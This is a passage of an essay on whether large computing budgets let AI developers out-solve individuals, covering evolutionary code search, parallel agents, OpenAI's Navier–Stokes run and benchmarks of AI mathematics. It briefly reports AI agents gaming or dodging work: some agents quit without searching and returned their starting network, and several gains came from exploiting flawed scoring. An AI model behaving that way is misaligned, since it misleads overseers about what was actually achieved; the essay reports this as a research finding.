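The descendants of an early high-scoring program can fill the database and crowd out other programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques for preserving variety. Island models divide the population into groups that evolve mostly apart. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if the short one scores worse.

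Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years.

The model doesn't change during such a search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that this distinguishes AlphaEvolve from methods that retrain a model on the problem it is working on. All the search's gains are stored in the database of programs, and anyone with a copy could continue from there. The method isn't exclusive to large developers. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that runs on freely downloadable models, and Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has announced that AlphaEvolve is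 generally available to Google Cloud customers.

In some searches, the evolved programs are themselves search programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this "search mode". The model uses a lot of computation to design a search strategy, but an ordinary computer can then apply it to a very large number of candidates with little computation for each. The system can therefore try far more candidates than it makes calls to the model.

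Agents working in teams can share written findings as well as programs and scores. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, an environment in which typically six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. An agent can read why an approach failed and avoid many similar attempts, but it can also adopt another agent's mistake. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combine agent teams with formal verification to improve algorithms for quantum computers.

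### Is it still trial and error?

One way to tell blind search from organised search is to check whether the result of one attempt affects the next. In independent sampling it doesn't, so "blind trial and error" is a fair description. In the other structures, the success rate p changes as the search goes on, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n no longer applies. A system that makes good use of earlier results should clearly beat independent sampling that uses the same amount of computing.

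Elaborate search methods often do no better than simple ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simple methods. One has a model write programs independently and keeps the best, and the other shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully before asking for more. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary system on an equal budget.

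Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that evolution can look better than it is because researchers usually give each method the same number of proposals. Evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs, so they use far more tokens. In 600 logged runs, evolution used about six times as much computing as independent sampling for the same number of proposals. When they gave independent sampling six times as many attempts and removed results that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution's advantage was at most 5% in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one task, it was 23% to 28%.

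Some evidence does favour evolution, however. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a test on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Evolution kept improving the programs over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But the comparison measured effort in proposals rather than computing, so evolution may have used more computing.

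On many of these benchmarks, evolutionary search does little more than make many guesses and filter them well. On a few tasks, earlier results guide later attempts, and a well-organised search can replace a good deal of computing. Somebody starting on a new problem usually won't know whether earlier results will help in this way.

### Four ways to spend 500 evaluations

Yang and Cao tested how much the search structure matters when everything else stays the same. They used 12 tasks that involve speeding up software, including programs that blur images, encrypt data and match text patterns. The same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, proposed every change. It wrote each proposal in a single response based on the task and the results so far, and could not run tools before answering.

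Yang and Cao compared hill climbing, beam search, tree search and evolutionary search. Each method had 500 evaluations per task, could keep up to 64 candidates at a time, and ran three times with different random seeds. The researchers recorded the best score after every evaluation and averaged it over the whole run. A search that finds a good program after 50 evaluations can therefore get a much higher average than one that needs 450, even if both end with the same score.

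No search structure was best on every task. On image blurring and two other tasks, beam search got close to its final level early. Evolutionary search was best on two tasks where changes often made the program crash, probably because a population can survive a run of bad changes. On the encryption task, hill climbing eventually found the fastest program, but beam search had a better average because it improved sooner. The choice of structure hardly mattered on two easy tasks. With larger budgets, tree and evolutionary search often matched or overtook beam search.

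Since nobody can be sure of the right structure in advance, Yang and Cao built one that adapts, which they call fluid search. It runs many chains of revisions and decides after each result which chain deserves the next evaluation. Each chain gets a priority:

priority = ρ + q + ½ √(ln(n + 1) / (m + 1))

Here ρ is the share of the chain's last five evaluations that improved it, and q is a score from 0 to 1 comparing its best program with the best found anywhere. The chain has had m evaluations out of n in total. The last term is a bonus for chains that have had relatively few evaluations.

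Suppose the search has made 100 evaluations, 20 of them on chain A. Only the latest of A's last five attempts was an improvement, and its best program scores 90% of the overall best. Its priority is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.23, or 1.33. Chain B has had two evaluations, both failures, and its program scores 50% of the best, so its priority is 0 + 0.5 + 0.62, or 1.12. If these are the two leading chains, A gets the next evaluation. If A then fails five times in a row, its priority drops to 1.11 and B gets the next evaluation.

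Fluid search also restarts chains that stop improving, often from a good program that another chain found. It uses only 16 chains for the first 150 evaluations, then up to 64.

Yang and Cao expressed each average as a share of the best score that any search reached on the task. Fluid search got 0.780, and beam search, the best of the four fixed structures, got 0.718. Knowing the best fixed structure for every task in advance would have raised the score to 0.784. Without that knowledge, a searcher could run all four structures and keep the best result, but that would take 2,000 evaluations instead of 500. On these tasks, fluid search did almost as well by adapting, with a quarter of the evaluations.

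That is encouraging for an individual, who can use the same method. It also suggests starting with few chains. After about 120 evaluations, beam search had built up four generations of changes, while a search that spread the same evaluations over 64 chains would have made only one or two changes to each. But *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the best way to divide evaluations between separate starts and longer runs depended on the task, the method and the total budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with one start was the best with 40.

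Fluid search may do less well on other tasks, because Yang and Cao designed its features after seeing how the fixed structures performed on the same 12 tasks. The results also rest on only three runs per task. Organisations can use fluid search as well as individuals, so it improves what both can achieve on a given budget. On several tasks even the strongest searches stopped improving, and Yang and Cao suggest that the model may have been unable to produce the idea needed to go further.

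### A search that cost $7.59

Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, an independent researcher, built the search system described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) for one person with a laptop and a cloud account. Each trial is much larger than a single answer. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 works for up to about an hour, writes and runs its own search programs, and leaves notes. Each problem gets from a handful to about 15 trials.

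In one run, Ganesan pointed the system to a table of records for sorting networks and did not intervene again. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators that sorts every possible input. Each comparator compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. An agent chose the case of 31 inputs, where the smallest known network has 180 comparators. Nobody had improved on that number since 2017, though it has been proven only that at least 141 comparators are needed.

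Checking is exact because a network that sorts every input made of zeros and ones sorts every possible input. The verifier tests all 2^31 zero-one inputs, about 2.1 billion, in around 15 seconds.

| Stage | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem and write the verifier | $2.03 | 31 inputs, record of 180 |
| Try to fool the verifier | $0.89 | It rejected all 23 attempts |
| Search | $4.12 | Six agent runs, no new record |
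| Check the result independently and report | $0.55 | A tie at 180 |

The closest attempt used 179 comparators and failed on only one of the 2.1 billion inputs. It may not be close to a solution, because nobody knows whether a working network with 179 comparators exists. Two of the six agents judged the task hopeless and returned the network they had started with, without searching.

The run also contained an error that more computing would not have fixed. The agent that set up the task reversed the scoring range, so smaller networks got lower scores. A working network with 179 comparators would have scored 0.364, compared with 0.455 for the existing record. The system reports its highest-scoring solution, so it would have left this new record unreported in its files.

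Two other unattended runs ended in ties, and the three cost $27.42 in total. Ganesan had more success when he chose the problems, wrote the verifiers and updated the agents' notes himself. These campaigns cost about $180 in model usage, covered 14 problems and produced four results that beat the published records in quantum information.

One of the four was a circuit that prepares a state for quantum error correction. The published records used 44 gates in eight layers or 45 gates in seven. In the first session, all four trials returned the starting circuit. In the second, an agent rewrote the test program to run about 100 times as fast and replaced the old measure of closeness to a solution, which recognised only one of several equivalent forms of success. The new search found a circuit with 44 gates in six layers within a minute, in a trial that cost $2.86. It then ran about ten billion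 more evaluations without finding one with 43 gates.

"Trial and error" describes only part of that search. The computer tried circuits very quickly and almost blindly, but the agent had first worked out why the earlier search was failing. Most trials produced no such insight. Of 104 recorded trials in the 14 campaigns, 39 improved on their starting point, and flawed scoring accounted for some or all of the gain in eight of those. On the six problems that Ganesan examined most closely, every new best came in the first or second round of a session, so simply adding rounds would probably have helped little.

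### Why 10,000 agents are not 10,000 times as fast

The claim about large budgets assumes that work can go on in parallel. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, gives the limit when some of it can't. Let s be the share of the work that must happen in sequence and N the number of agents. The sequential part takes as long as before, while the rest takes 1/N of the time, so

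speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the work has to be done in sequence, 20 agents finish about 10 times as fast as one, 100 agents about 17 times and 10,000 agents 19.96 times. The speedup never reaches 20 times, however many agents are added. An individual with 20 agents would therefore take only about twice as long as an organisation with 500 times as many.

This limit hardly affects independent sampling, because the trials can run in parallel and together take only as long as the longest one. It affects organised search more, because each step that builds on earlier results has to wait for them. A chain of 500 revisions takes 500 rounds, however many other chains run beside it. Systems that are better at using feedback do more of their work sequentially.

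Money for more machines can sometimes shorten each step of a search. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate. Evaluations that long would leave time for few generations on a single machine, but 100 machines can often finish one in about an hour. An organisation can also use extra machines to run a larger search in the same time.

### Duplicated effort

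Agents working in parallel may duplicate each other's work. If 100 agents each pick at random from 100 equally attractive approaches, they try about 63 different ones on average. Covering 99 of the 100 takes about 460 agents choosing at random, but only 99 if a coordinator gives each agent a different approach. Real agents tend to prefer some approaches to others, which makes the duplication worse.

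In Ganesan's system, every agent working on a problem about sets of measurements in quantum theory searched around the best known solution, and about 35,000 attempts to improve on it ended at that same solution. Notes on what earlier sessions tried reduce this repeated work. If two chains arrive at the same program and stay there, fluid search restarts one of them from a different program. It waits before doing so because chains that match for a moment may soon diverge.

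Some duplication is worthwhile when any one attempt might fail. The economics article *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that competing firms may duplicate more research than is useful, even after allowing for the better chance of success. An organisation that directs all its own agents can avoid some of this excess, so it may beat a thousand individuals who have the same combined budget but work separately on a famous problem without publishing their failures.

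### When it pays to work in parallel

Economists studied this choice long before AI developers faced it. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects in US Air Force research when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes an example Nelson published in 1961. Each prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The developer can build several prototypes at once and complete the best one.

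| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is both cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the developer from finishing a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three in parallel is best. But Scherer objects that Nelson left out the strategy in the last row, in which the developer builds another prototype only after a disappointing one. This strategy is the cheapest and slowest of the four, and with these figures it is best if a month of delay costs less than about $500,000.

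Loch and colleagues worked out the best mixture of the two approaches. In their basic model, exactly one of several candidates is right, and a test shows for certain whether a candidate is right. Each test has a fixed cost, and so does the delay from each round of testing. The developer should test candidates in batches, starting with the most likely. If the delay from one round costs at least as much as testing every candidate, the developer should test them all at once. As tests become more expensive relative to delay, the batches shrink until the developer tests one candidate at a time.

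For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates and the delay from each round of testing counts as much as ten tests. The best plan is to test 40 candidates, then 30, then 20, then 10, stopping when the right one turns up. On average, the tests and delays in this plan add up to the equivalent of 85 tests, compared with 110 for testing all 100 at once and about 556 for testing them one by one.

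In this model, a failed test only rules out one candidate. Working in sequence becomes more attractive if failures also show which remaining candidates are promising, as clicks do for the safe, or if results come back faster. Loch and colleagues contrast drug discovery, where cheaper tests led companies to test hundreds or thousands of compounds at once, with car design, where computer simulation made feedback almost immediate. AI makes many trials both cheaper and quicker, so it doesn't always favour parallel work.

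An AI developer racing its rivals also has more to lose from delay than an individual with no deadline. The developer may sensibly pay for thousands of simultaneous attempts, even though many will turn out to be unnecessary. The individual can run a few, study the results and then choose the next ones. If the results are informative, the individual may reach the same answer later for much less money.

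## What the AI results in mathematics show

OpenAI's September 2026 search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is the strongest evidence for the claim that developers with large computing budgets can out-solve individuals. Groups of agents worked in parallel on different approaches, and OpenAI's staff passed findings between them. Most other AI results in mathematics cost thousands of times less, and a better model may have mattered more than a larger budget for many of them.

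### Eighty-eight hours on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which is called a singularity or blow-up. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, counteracts blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

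OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they decided to try the new model on all the open ones. By OpenAI's account, the run went like this:

1. Staff gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.
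2. Staff also posed some easier problems. One asked the same question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, without needing an outside force on the fluid.
3. Navier–Stokes now looked like the most promising target. OpenAI moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The groups tried a variety of approaches. After some time, staff used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that succeeded had received such prompts.
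5. The solution arrived on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once.
6. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

The proof settles version C, and D along with it. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and accelerating until its speed becomes infinite.

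The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. If the successful group wrote nearly all of those tokens, each of its 10,000 agents wrote about 13 million, or roughly ten million words. Because the agents exchanged messages, their attempts were not independent, so the formula for independent trials cannot show how much the extra agents helped. Part of the work was also sequential, because the agents already had the Euler solution when they started the final stage. If the Euler group began on the first day, that stage lasted less than 40 hours.

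### What the run cost

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Binder estimated the cost at $2.7 million, based on the amount of computation.

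These estimates are closer than they look, because customers pay more for a token than the developer spends to produce it. Willison points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. His calculation also leaves out the tokens that the agents read, and there may have been many of these, given how many messages the agents sent. None of the figures includes the cost of training the model.

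Even the lowest estimate is far beyond a personal budget, and no subscription offered the model that OpenAI used.

The Euler result was much cheaper. OpenAI did not publish a token count for it, but 100 agents worked for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours in total. If they wrote tokens as fast as the agents working on Navier–Stokes, the Euler solution would cost very roughly $40,000 to $90,000 at Astra's public price. A university department or some individuals could afford that.

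### More agents, or a better model?

Several things changed together during the run, so OpenAI would have had to give the same model and hints to a smaller group of agents to find out whether the solution needed 10,000. It has not reported such a test.

The model was new, and OpenAI describes it as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. It also improved during the run, because OpenAI was still training it and moved the agents to a newer version when one became available. The agents that finished the proof therefore had a better model than those that started it. They also had more agents working with them and the Euler solution to draw on.

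People also steered the work. They suggested the easier problems, saw that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, reassigned the agents and arranged the exchange of findings. OpenAI does not describe anyone contributing a mathematical idea, but people's decisions about where to use 130 billion tokens contributed a lot to the search.

The Navier–Stokes run is good evidence that a developer with a large budget can solve problems faster than mathematicians working without AI, who had not solved this one in 90 years. It is weaker evidence that the budget let OpenAI solve a problem that a smaller budget could not. The Euler result shows that 100 agents using this model could solve a famous problem, and nobody has shown that 1,000 agents would have failed on Navier–Stokes.

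The same budget can also fail to produce solutions, as it did with other Millennium problems. The agents wrote about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI announced only one solution from that work, for Euler. OpenAI took agents off those problems, some of which may have needed more time. A month later the company reported advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems, though not necessarily solutions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

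### Most solutions are cheap

Binder puts the average cost of nine solved problems at about $110, roughly 1/25,000 of his figure for Navier–Stokes. The most expensive of the nine took about 50 times as much computation as the cheapest, which implies a range of roughly $7 to $330. Translating a proof into Lean usually costs more than finding it. Binder puts the average at $940 for the 49 problems with data.

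He assumes that a person would need at least one research paper's worth of effort to solve such a problem, or about 0.37 years of full-time work. AI is therefore far faster than people working without it, and on these problems that advantage does not depend on a large budget.

The ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 were similarly cheap to find. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, or about $200 each, although Willison took it as the cost of each one. OpenAI used the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra costs about twice as much per token, so the same tokens would cost about $4,000 at its prices.

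| Result | Estimated cost of finding the solution |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | $2.7 million to $6.5 million |
| Euler without an outside force | $40,000 to $90,000 |
| Average October 2026 result | $100 to $1,000 |
| Average August 2026 result | about $200 |
| Average of Binder's nine problems | about $110 |

All these figures are rough. Binder calls his own "highly uncertain" because the developers publish little and do so inconsistently. Individual results can also differ greatly from the average. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than the average three hours of computing.

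Still, running 10,000 agents was clearly not the usual method. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result used between 1 and 20 million tokens. A single agent in the Navier–Stokes group wrote about that many.

Developers have the most reason to spend money on the most famous problems, so if money were decisive, those problems should be solved fastest. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers. Since May 2026, AI or people working with it have solved five of the top ten, four of the next 20, and 86 of the 270 after that. The high share in the top ten may reflect extra effort or, as Binder says, luck, but fame makes little difference among the other 290.

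### The cost of failures

The cost of a successful solution is not the cost of obtaining one, because the developer also pays for failures. Let S be the average cost of a success, F the average cost of a failure and q the share of problems that the model solves. Then

cost per solution = S + F × (1 − q)/q

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark that counted AI models' failures as well as their successes, and shows how much the failures matter. The models were given 68 open conjectures from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, chose the conjectures in advance for their interest and apparent difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

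GPT-6 Astra found solutions in two of its 68 attempts, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other 66 each used their full $300 budget. Including those failures, each solution cost about $10,000, more than 40 times the average of about $230 for the successful attempts alone.

The benchmark also shows that a failure can cost more than a success, because an agent stops once it finds a proof but otherwise continues until it has spent its budget.

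Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark partly in response to Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also objected that developers often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used and the amount of human guidance.

OpenAI called its August results "a selection" and did not say how many problems it had tried. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, repeated a rumour that it had tried about 500. If that is right and each failure also cost $200, the ten results cost $100,000, or $10,000 each. But this is hearsay, and Leech and colleagues mention a success rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two figures cannot both be right if they refer to the same set of problems.

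The October ratio of nearly eleven problems per result overstates the model's success rate, because OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The model tried about 17 problems for each full solution. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

Success rates were low elsewhere too. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean, and that it resolved nine.

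OpenAI can try 4,000 problems and publish whatever it solves, while a mathematician who cares about only one of them will probably not get a solution. So a large budget buys a long list of results even if it adds little to the chance of solving any particular problem. This supports the claim that organisations solve more problems, which is easy to mistake for the claim that they solve harder ones.

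### Keeping either the budget or the model fixed

The Erdős benchmark is also the best available test of whether the budget or the model matters more. With the same budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

Astra's lead of two solved conjectures to none is unlikely to be luck. Adamczewski and Bloom ran it several more times on those two conjectures, and it succeeded in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models made a total of eight attempts at the same conjectures, and every attempt failed.

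The researchers then kept Astra and spent more. They made further attempts with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's set-up, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Astra had now solved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
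| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

One success on problem 1 came in the main test. The system had calculated Astra's costs using an older model's lower prices, so an attempt could cost more than $500 before it stopped. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this success in the main score because it cost more than $300.

A larger budget therefore helped on three conjectures. If Astra's true success rate on problem 548 is one in three, making three attempts instead of one raises the chance of solving it from 33% to 70%. Problem 1 is a notable gain because Erdős posed it in 1931 and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". But these successes cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so a determined individual could have paid for them.

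More spending solved none of the other 63 conjectures. The researchers completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, and all failed. Two to five failures are too few to estimate the success rate on a single problem, but together the failures suggest an average success rate below about 2%. Spending eleven times as much reduced the unsolved share of all the conjectures from 97% to 93%. With an exponent of 0.3, like those measured on competition problems, that share would have fallen to about half.

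These extra attempts were not a systematic experiment, and the test may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and then use up its budget while writing it in Lean. Spending $220,000 across 68 conjectures also doesn't show what spending millions of dollars on one would do. Within the range tested, though, the results are consistent with extra trials helping mainly on problems of medium difficulty. Problems 74 and 126 were easy enough for Astra to solve without extra trials, and most of the others were too hard for extra trials to help.

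Repeating attempts at the same problem was also worthwhile, because they sometimes produced different arguments. After a quick examination, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contained three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

### First Proof

The Erdős benchmark compared models that were, or soon would be, available to individuals. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, allows a comparison with developers' internal systems. In February 2026 they released the first round, ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They had solved all ten but kept the answers encrypted, so no model could have read them.

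The best public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but experts found only two correct, according to The Sociable. Outside groups using systems that combined several models solved three. Google and OpenAI between them solved eight, at least in part.

The increase from two to three suggests that running public models in a more elaborate way helped a little. The jump to eight is larger, but it combines the effects of better models, more computing and human help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes using a model that was still improving during the week. Staff suggested that it retry strategies that looked promising, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The organisers did not formally grade the answers or check how much people had helped. The first round therefore shows that the developers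 were ahead, but not why.

The second round was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested only public models and systems built on them. The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and systems from three academic teams. The organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit, and 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

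Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one problem, in metric geometry.

These results give some evidence that more computing helped. Abouzaid and colleagues first tested candidate problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten problems eventually chosen. Systems that could use the same generation of models for up to a day then solved seven. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not in the earlier trial, so the time limit was not the only difference. Abouzaid and colleagues also concluded that an academic team can improve on the model it uses, at a "substantial financial cost".

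Part of that cost comes from revising proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of the academic systems, in which one agent writes a proof and another criticises it. Its developers also tried it on 33 open problems, most of them from mathematicians at ETH Zurich. A review of the logs suggested that the system solved some problems only after several rounds of criticism, but this is weak evidence because a model did the review.

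Public systems have kept improving. In October 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) credited a system called Ansatz with passing all ten second-round problems, one of them for a partial result. That score is hard to compare with the seven because the study used its own grading, with a model as the verifier, and the human solutions had been public since June.

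First Proof supports the claim that developers can solve problems sooner than individuals more than the claim that they can solve problems individuals can't. In February the developers were well ahead of anyone using public models. By June, public systems could solve most of a new set of research problems, even though the organisers had removed those that ordinary public models could easily solve.

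### What individuals have solved

Individuals have also produced new results with public models, such as Rybin's disproof and Ganesan's records in quantum information. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reported that several Erdős problems had moved from "open" to "solved" within weeks, and that AI was credited in many of the solutions.

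Counting such results can mislead readers about what individuals can do. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. He names three exceptions, problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields. Unreleased OpenAI models solved all three, one in May and two among the ten August results.

So the developers did solve the more important problems first. But they spent little to do it, at least in August, which suggests that their advantage came from the model rather than the budget. In support of this, Alpöge reports that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of the August results within a day. Someone with a public model and a modest budget might have solved those problems if they had thought to try them.

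### The rumour and the race

The hardest case to classify is the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Willison, they worked on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, relying heavily on Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. They showed that the Euler equations can blow up when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. They checked the proof in Lean, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, and according to Scientific American, the two began working through it step by step.

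Their work started the rumour that prompted OpenAI's run. OpenAI's researchers believed that the two had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only after finishing their own proof that the two had solved the forced Euler problem. The rumour was exaggerated, but it may still have been valuable. If a developer thinks that a $3 million search has a 1% chance of success, it expects to spend $300 million per solution. If a rumour raises the estimated chance to 30%, the expected cost falls to $10 million, and the search becomes much easier to justify.

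Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for people to find it with AI agents. An organisation with a large budget gains the most from such hints because it can assign thousands of agents to a problem within hours.

Buckmaster suspects that his work with Alpöge gave OpenAI more than encouragement. He alleges that OpenAI's team turned to the versions with an outside force after hearing about that work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer.

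OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It also says that the proofs differ significantly, and it recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

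If Buckmaster is right about the change of direction, the run shows how quickly a large budget can exploit somebody else's insight, but is weaker evidence on whether it can replace that insight. If OpenAI is right, its agents worked on all four versions and found the approach themselves. Either way, two people took almost a year to solve the forced Euler problem, and OpenAI then solved the unforced version in about two days and Navier–Stokes in less than four. This strongly supports the speed version of the claim, although OpenAI also had the better model.

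On 20 November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu did the same for the Euler equations. Terence Tao wrote that both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

A team of two produced the unforced Navier–Stokes result 11 weeks after OpenAI's result, which took 10,000 agents and doesn't go as far. This may be only weak evidence against the reach version, because the team could study OpenAI's published proof, which might have made the task easier.

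Alpöge is also not a typical individual. According to Binder, he solved the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, working with internal Claude models. If he had similar help with the fluid equations, the November proofs show one developer overtaking another and provide little evidence of what a person with a public model and a personal budget could have done.

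## When right answers are hard to recognise

OpenAI could check its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, but few fields have such a reliable verifier. Without one, high coverage may be of little use, because selection (choosing one answer to submit) can be very unreliable.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. At least one answer was right on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43%. Choosing the answer by vote would therefore have discarded a right one on more than half of the problems.

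### Kinds of verifier

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Its true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The table lists common verifiers, roughly from most to least reliable. Laboratory experiments can also verify answers, though slowly.

| Verifier | Reliability | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|
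| Proof checker | Almost never accepts a false proof of the statement as written | Cheap to run, but someone must first write the proof in formal language |
| Expert readers | High, with some disagreement | Hours or days of scarce time |
| Software tests | Depends on how thorough the tests are | Usually seconds |
| Learned scoring models and model judges | Often accept plausible wrong answers | Up to about the cost of another answer |
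| Majority vote | Right only if the most common answer is right | Nothing beyond the trials themselves |

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs, so a wrong program passes if its mistakes affect only other inputs. Iyengar used a larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% had passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The pattern held across 17 models, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A developer that improves its model may therefore also need better tests.

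A learned scoring model is trained to rate answers using examples of good and bad ones. A model judge is an ordinary language model asked whether an answer is right. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. A judge's approval therefore less than doubles the odds that an answer is right.

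A majority vote works only when answers are short enough to match. Two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely use the same wording, so voting is of little use in research mathematics.

### How many accepted answers are right?

Let p be the success rate per trial, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. A trial yields a right answer that the verifier accepts with probability tp, and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability f(1 − p). Therefore

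share of accepted answers that are right = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The number of trials does not appear in this formula. More trials produce more right answers and more wrong ones, in the same proportion.

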